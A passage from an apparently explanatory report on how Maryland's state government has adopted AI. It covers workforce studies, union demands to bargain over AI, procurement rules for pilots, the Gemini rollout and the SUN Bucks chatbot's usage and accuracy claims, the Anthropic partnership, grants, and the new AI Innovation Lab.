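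The state also planned to learn from federal bodies that had succeeded in recruiting AI specialists, such as the AI Corps. Its founder, Michael Boyce, later became Maryland's senior advisor.

The skills analysis was due by June 2025. The two departments then had until September to gather information from agencies and union representatives, analyse the results and share recommendations. In February 2026, the Department of Labor still listed its workforce impact analysis and its meetings with interested groups as "ongoing efforts". The slides included no findings about state government jobs.

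Several published figures could easily pass for results of this study, but they cover all workers in Maryland:

- The Senate slides include a US Treasury estimate that 29.5% of Maryland's workers are highly exposed to AI, a share second only to that of the District of Columbia. "Exposed" means that AI could help with, automate or reshape a large share of the tasks in a job.
- The governor's Innovation Team estimated that 39.6% of the workforce is in occupations at high risk of automation, as WBFF reported. The team used large language models to rate whether AI could do the tasks in each occupation. It called the work preliminary and said that the findings did not represent the administration's position.
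- The Comptroller of Maryland's *Maryland AI Economic Impact Tracker* (2026) follows AI's effects on jobs and businesses across the state.

The Comptroller's tracker includes projected job losses, but the Treasury's and the Innovation Team's estimates do not forecast them. Figures for the whole workforce are also of little use to a state agency manager, who needs to know which tasks AI should take over and what the staff should learn. The roadmap planned new types of course based on the workforce findings, so the delay may be one reason training for particular jobs is still in preparation.

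### Consultation or bargaining?

The roadmap's goal is to use AI in ways that "enhance, rather than replace" state workers. It promises only to consult unions, but the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, which represents more than 350,000 union members in public and private jobs, wants the right to negotiate.

Donna Edwards, the federation's president, submitted proposals for the February 2026 hearing with Bell and colleagues. Under these proposals, the talks would cover how an employer uses AI, what data it collects, and how the technology affects duties, performance reviews and staffing levels. She also wanted workers to be able to choose whether to share their data, and called for unions and managers to run training together. Her main argument for involving workers was that they know how a new tool will affect their work and its safety.

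Consultation would give workers much less power than bargaining, because an agency could listen to a union's objections and proceed anyway. Bargaining would require the agency to seek an agreement, which would better protect workers against unwanted monitoring or job cuts. But bargaining could also delay harmless tools, such as a grammar checker, unless the two sides agreed to exclude minor uses.

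AFSCME Maryland also wants to bargain over AI in state jobs, though it calls the governor's principles and his commitment not to displace state workers "promising". It asks for continued oversight and good training. In its survey, a majority of respondents who work in offices had concerns about AI at work. The union does not give the exact share or the number of respondents, who may not be typical of all state employees.

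One complaint in the survey is relevant to the promise not to replace workers. An assistant office manager at the State Department of Assessments and Taxation said that an AI system for processing property deeds "makes many mistakes" and had slowed the work down. The manager also said that, because of the system, the department was not refilling clerical posts when people left. This is one employee's account, and the department may have had other reasons. But it shows how AI could reduce the number of state jobs without layoffs. A promise to protect current employees would not prevent that, but an agreement on staffing levels might.

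Moore has not explained how he would enforce the promise. When WBFF asked him in September 2026 for his plan on AI and jobs, he mentioned "guardrails" and community involvement but did not name any specific protection for workers who lose their jobs.

Unions gained some power in contract talks in 2026, when the General Assembly passed a bill on binding arbitration for certain state workers, according to the Maryland State & DC AFL-CIO's *Legislative Synopsis* (2026). Under binding arbitration, an outside arbitrator settles the terms if the two sides cannot agree. The change does not cover the University System of Maryland. It would help unions on AI only if the state has to negotiate over AI. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a resolution from the national union, calls for that requirement in federal, state and local government.

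Maryland's next main agreement with AFSCME could settle the matter by including terms on AI. The current one ends on 31 December 2026, according to their *Amendment to the Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

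## The pilots and tools agencies have used

Part G of the governor's order called for test infrastructure, a repeatable process for buying and running trials, and help for agencies. Agencies began using AI tools before that process was ready. By late 2025, thousands of employees were using Google's Gemini, and a public chatbot had been answering questions about a food benefit since June.

### The missing playbook

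The Department of General Services does not appear to have published a playbook for AI pilots. The closest thing to one is the "competitive proof of concept", a purchasing method in the AI Governance Act that did not work as lawmakers intended.

Under the January 2025 text of the code on FindLaw, an agency that wanted to run such a trial first needed permission from the Secretary of Information Technology. The Secretary could grant it if the agency had the staff and technology to manage a trial and promised regular status updates. The agency then invited proposals and could pay one or more vendors to run the trial.

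The Attorney General's office advised that the law covered tests and pilots but not full use, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. After a successful trial, the agency had to hold a separate procurement to award the main contract, though the trial's vendor could bid for it. An agency could go through two rounds of purchasing for one tool, which removes much of the reason to start with a small trial.

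The Maryland Department of General Services discovered the problem when it set up a workgroup to put the law into practice. On 24 March 2026, more than two years after the order, it told a Senate committee that the framework was "not functioning as designed" in its testimony, *State Procurement* (2026).

Since 1 June, the Maryland General Assembly's *State Procurement* (2026) has allowed an agency to run a trial and award the full contract through a single solicitation. The state's chief procurement officer must approve this, as must the Secretary of Information Technology if the product is information technology. The agency must also advertise the solicitation on the state's purchasing site, whatever its value.

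The new method should be faster, but a vendor that missed the original solicitation may never get to bid, even if the trial shows that the agency needs something different from what it first described.

The 2026 law also requires General Services to write regulations for the method. Those regulations could serve as the purchasing half of a playbook. Agencies would still need advice on running a trial, such as how long it should last and what result would justify going beyond the trial.

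### The first trials, in 2024

The *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap*, the Governor's AI Subcabinet's January 2025 roadmap, lists early state proofs of concept at the Department of the Environment, the state's Open Data Portal and MDThink, a technology platform for health and human services. It does not describe what the proofs of concept tested. Health and human services agencies kept their trials to internal, low-risk work.

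The Departments of Health and Human Services planned to assess the MDThink trials during 2025 and, if they were useful, prepare for wider adoption. Neither the February 2026 slides by Bell and colleagues nor the case studies on the State of Maryland's AI site include an outcome for any of the three trials, so it is unclear whether any of them became a working service.

### Where the main tools stand

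The later tools are better documented, though none of the results below comes from an independent evaluation.

| Tool | Latest known stage | Published result | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for state employees | Regular use since March 2025 | About 12,500 active users; more than $400,000 saved on one project | State officials |
| Chatbot for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit | Regular use since June 2025 | 17,000 users; correct answers in 97% of test scenarios | DoIT counted users; the state's benefits team ran the test |
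| Repair assistant for state vehicles | Built by February 2026, extent of use unclear | Forecast saving of $1 million to $1.5 million a year | Governor's office published the forecast |
| Claude assistant for benefits applicants | Planned in November 2025 | None | |
| Claude for benefits caseworkers | Planned in November 2025 | None | |
| Portal for environmental site assessments | In development in November 2025 | None | |
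| Grant-funded tools for benefits and labour services | Planned in December 2025 | None | |

### Gemini for state employees

DoIT first let agencies turn on Gemini in March 2025, after its data, privacy, security and AI staff had vetted the tool. Each agency's chief information officer decides whether to turn it on, DoIT's Lauren Maffeo said in StateTech's *Inside Maryland DoIT's "Demos, Not Memos" Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The state already subscribed to Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, and officials said Gemini came at no additional cost.

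By the autumn, 59 agencies were using it. Nearly 43,000 employees had access and about 12,500 of them (29%) were active users, according to Government Technology's *Maryland Expands AI Integration Across State Government*. The slides DoIT showed senators in February 2026 did not update those figures.

A 29% share after about seven months is respectable for an optional tool. But the figures don't include a definition of "active", which could mean daily use or one prompt a month. They also don't measure whether the work got faster or better.

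Maffeo described mostly modest uses. She found meeting transcripts especially helpful because staff can listen instead of taking notes. She loads hers into another Google tool to search for tasks and decisions. A colleague used Gemini to measure dissatisfaction in raw data and look for its causes, to help decide which ageing technology to fix first.

Some employees were still unsure of the rules a year after the launch. The May 2026 list of AI uses from the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) includes an entry about a user at the Department of Budget and Management who wants to know which classes of data are allowed in Gemini. Staff should know this before they open the tool. According to another entry, DoIT's AI team intends to track Gemini use to plan training and licences, so the department may have better figures.

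### The $400,000 saving

Nishant Shah, then the state's senior AI advisor, told Government Technology that the Department of the Environment had saved more than $400,000 by using Gemini for internal tasks on its water infrastructure grant application instead of buying a vendor's product.

The figure is money the department did not spend, so it depends on what the department would otherwise have done. The saving could be real if the department was about to accept a vendor's quote, but the vendor's price is the wrong comparison if staff would have done the work by hand, as agencies often do. Shah did not name a vendor or explain how the department reached the figure.

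The estimate should also subtract the hours employees spent on the work, including checking Gemini's output. A vendor's product might have done more, or kept working for later applications. The saving is plausible for a single project, but multiplying it across 59 agencies would be a mistake.

The inventory is little help. It lists the title "Clean Water Infrastructure Financing Applications" beside a State Highway Administration chatbot that answers employees' personnel questions. The title is probably misplaced, as others in the list are. The most likely match at the Department of the Environment (MDE) is a Gemini entry described only as "To streamline workflows and automate manual tasks at MDE."

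### The SUN Bucks chatbot

SUN Bucks is a federally funded benefit that helps families buy groceries in the summer, when children cannot get school meals. In 2026 it was worth $120 per child for families already receiving certain other benefits, and the state enrolled most eligible children automatically, according to the Maryland Governor's Office.

The chatbot went live in June 2025 and runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Residents can ask it about the programme at any hour, in English or Spanish, on a computer or phone, and can restart the conversation if it goes wrong. It provides information, and the state has not announced any role for it in deciding who receives the benefit. The state also has not announced which documents it draws on or when it passes a question to a person.

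Bell and colleagues told the Senate that 17,000 people had used the chatbot for 48,000 interactions by February 2026, or just under three each. Shah had reported over 16,000 users in the autumn, so most people probably used it during the summer. The governor's office has credited the chatbot with reducing calls, but has not published call numbers from before and after the launch.

Shah said research by the state's benefits team found that the chatbot answered correctly in 97% of scenarios. He did not say how many scenarios the team used, who wrote them, how it defined a correct answer or whether it tested both languages. A score of 97% could mean 29 out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000, and the larger test would be far more convincing. The choice of questions matters just as much, because a chatbot can do very well on payment dates and still fail to help a parent whose child has just changed schools.

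If the same error rate applied to all 48,000 interactions, about 1,400 answers would have been wrong. Most would probably do little harm, since most families do not have to apply, but a family that does could miss the benefit because of one wrong answer.

*Public Benefits Bench* is a more open test from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI wrote 459 scenarios about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main federal food aid programme, and had policy experts validate the marking criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% correctly, and Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough for SNAP guidance. It has since stopped testing new models, so the result does not cover later ones.

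That score does not show that Maryland's is wrong, because SNAP's rules are more complicated than those of SUN Bucks, and Vals AI tested general-purpose models rather than a chatbot built for one programme. But the gap is a good reason for the state to publish its method before it uses a similar assistant to answer questions about SNAP.

### Did the chatbot help 600,000 people?

No published evidence supports the state's claim that the chatbot helped "more than 600,000 Marylanders receive SUN Bucks". The claim comes from a November 2025 press release by the Governor's Office, *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*. Government Technology's *Maryland Leverages AI Partnership to Update Public Services* repeated it and attributed it to the state.

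The 600,000 figure is the number of children who received the benefit. In summer 2024, a year before the chatbot existed, SUN Bucks reached more than 605,000 students, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Maryland SUN Bucks Return for Summer 2025* (2025). The total for summer 2025 was 630,006.

The chatbot had 17,000 users, equal to less than 3% of the 600,000 people who got food aid. The comparison is rough, because one parent may have asked on behalf of several children, but the chatbot clearly did not help all 600,000. Most of them got the aid through automatic enrolment.

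There is better evidence for a much simpler project. In September 2025 the Department of Human Services and mRelief, a non-profit, texted 170,700 households that had received SUN Bucks to tell them they might qualify for SNAP all year. More than 2,700 families enrolled as a result, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Text campaign boosts SNAP for 2700 MD families* (2026). Some of them might have applied anyway, but enrolment is at least the outcome the state wanted, whereas the chatbot's figures measure only use.

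### The vehicle-repair assistant and other staff tools

The Department of Budget and Management worked with DoIT to build a "Gem", a customised version of Gemini, for people who drive state vehicles. A driver who needs an oil change or a tyre rotation asks it for a garage, and it suggests the closest, cheapest vendor on a list the department has vetted.

In November 2025 Maffeo said an agency was "exploring" the idea. By February the department had built the assistant, and in May the Office of Governor Wes Moore announced a forecast saving of $1 million to $1.5 million a year. The announcement did not include the assumptions behind the forecast or the number of drivers using the assistant. Any saving depends on how often drivers take the advice and how much more they would have paid elsewhere. The state could check the forecast fairly easily by comparing repair bills from before and after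 the launch.

Smaller tools have had less publicity. The State Highway Administration uses Claude to extract tables from long PDF files, and it has another tool that predicts the depth of groundwater and bedrock for its engineers. DoIT built software that turns videos of public meetings into documents and summaries. A tool called Legi-Assist rewrites dense legislation in clearer language. Several of these are sensible uses of AI because staff can check the output against the original file, recording or bill.

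### Anthropic, Percepta and the Rockefeller Foundation

Moore announced the state's largest AI partnership on 13 November 2025. It covers the Department of Labor, the Department of the Environment, the governor's Innovation Team and Maryland Benefits, which runs the state's online benefits platform.

Anthropic supplies Claude and technical support. Anthropic listed these planned uses:

- An assistant to help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid, cash assistance and WIC, a food programme for young children and their mothers, and to point out other benefits they may qualify for.
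- Help for caseworkers, who process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand, with checking documents and eligibility and with the policy on complex cases.
- A tool that shows where communities lack services such as fresh food and childcare.
- A possible AI training pilot for people early in their careers.

Percepta sends engineers to work with agency staff, mainly on permits and licences for housing. Since July 2025 the engineers have been helping to build a self-service portal for environmental site assessments, which check land for contamination. Shah told Route Fifty that he saw room for more of this work because Maryland issues more than 1,300 kinds of licence and permit.

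The Rockefeller Foundation provided funding, according to Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025), and also helps with strategic planning. The governor's office and Anthropic announced the partnership without disclosing its price, the contract length or the size of the foundation's contribution. Those terms matter because Percepta's platform, Mosaic, is central to the permitting work. Percepta works with several AI companies, so Maryland may find it easy to replace Claude but much harder to replace Mosaic. In its roadmap, the subcabinet had promised to avoid this kind of dependence on one vendor.

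The caseworker tools carry the most risk. They would handle confidential records and influence who gets food or medical care, so they would almost certainly count as high-risk under DoIT's policy and need an impact assessment before launch. Patrick Mulford, chief of staff in the DoIT secretary's office, has promised that staff will make every final decision on benefits, Governing reported. That is an important safeguard, but a caseworker with hundreds of files to clear may come to accept Claude's answers without much checking.

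It is unclear what the partnership has delivered. The SUN Bucks chatbot came before it, and work on the site-assessment portal had started four months earlier. In February 2026, DoIT was still telling senators that the partnership "will accelerate" benefits and permitting, and the governor's May announcement also described it as work in progress. Neither gave a launch date for the benefits assistant.

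### The $2.6 million in grants

In December 2025, Maryland won two grants worth just over $2.6 million over two years from the Public Benefit Innovation Fund, which belongs to the Center for Civic Futures. The Center also supported the Vals AI test. The fund received more than 400 applications from 45 states and made seven awards, according to *Maryland Secures AI Grants to Strengthen Delivery of Public Services* from the Maryland Governor's Office.

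The Department of Human Services and three other state health and benefits bodies share $1.2 million and are leading a project with other states to build tools that help people prove they meet the work requirements for SNAP and Medicaid. The Department of Labor has $1.45 million to test tools with two research groups based at Harvard. These include training simulators, document processing and software that guides staff through complex regulations.

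The work-verification project responds to a federal law of July 2025 that tightened work requirements and will make states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost of SNAP. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026) reported that Maryland's error rate was 13.64% in the 2024 fiscal year, above the 6% threshold, and that the penalty could reach $240 million a year. Even a small reduction in errors could save many times the amount of the grant, but officials have not forecast a saving.

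The state will judge the pilots by how long people take to submit their work information, feedback from community groups, and the speed and accuracy of its own processing, Mulford said in a news report carried by ArcaMax. It should also count eligible people who lose benefits because they never manage to submit anything. An average submission time would leave them out, though a confusing tool would hurt them most.

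### The AI Innovation Lab

In May 2026 Moore launched the AI Innovation Lab inside DoIT. The lab comes closest to providing the test infrastructure and agency help in part G, although it opened 28 months after the order. DoIT already had some test environments, which Maffeo was helping agencies use by November 2025.

An agency with an idea can build and test it in the Lab's "sandbox", a closed environment where a failure does not affect live services. The Lab also offers training, technical advice and ready-made software, including the components for a chatbot. Before a tool launches, Lab staff can "red team" it, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. If the pilot works, the Lab hands it over to the agency, which then runs and develops it.

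Pat McLoughlin, who runs Maryland Benefits, leads the Lab. Its staff are state employees, which should help the state keep the knowledge it gains. That is harder when outside engineers build the tools. Small agencies will find the handover difficult because they will need money and skilled people to maintain a tool after the Lab moves on.

Governor Wes Moore's office launched the Lab without announcing a budget, staff size or target for finished products, and it is unclear whether any pilot has completed the handover. The planned security testing is also narrow, because Moore's office promised it for the tools the Lab builds, while most entries in the state's inventory are commercial products such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grammarly.
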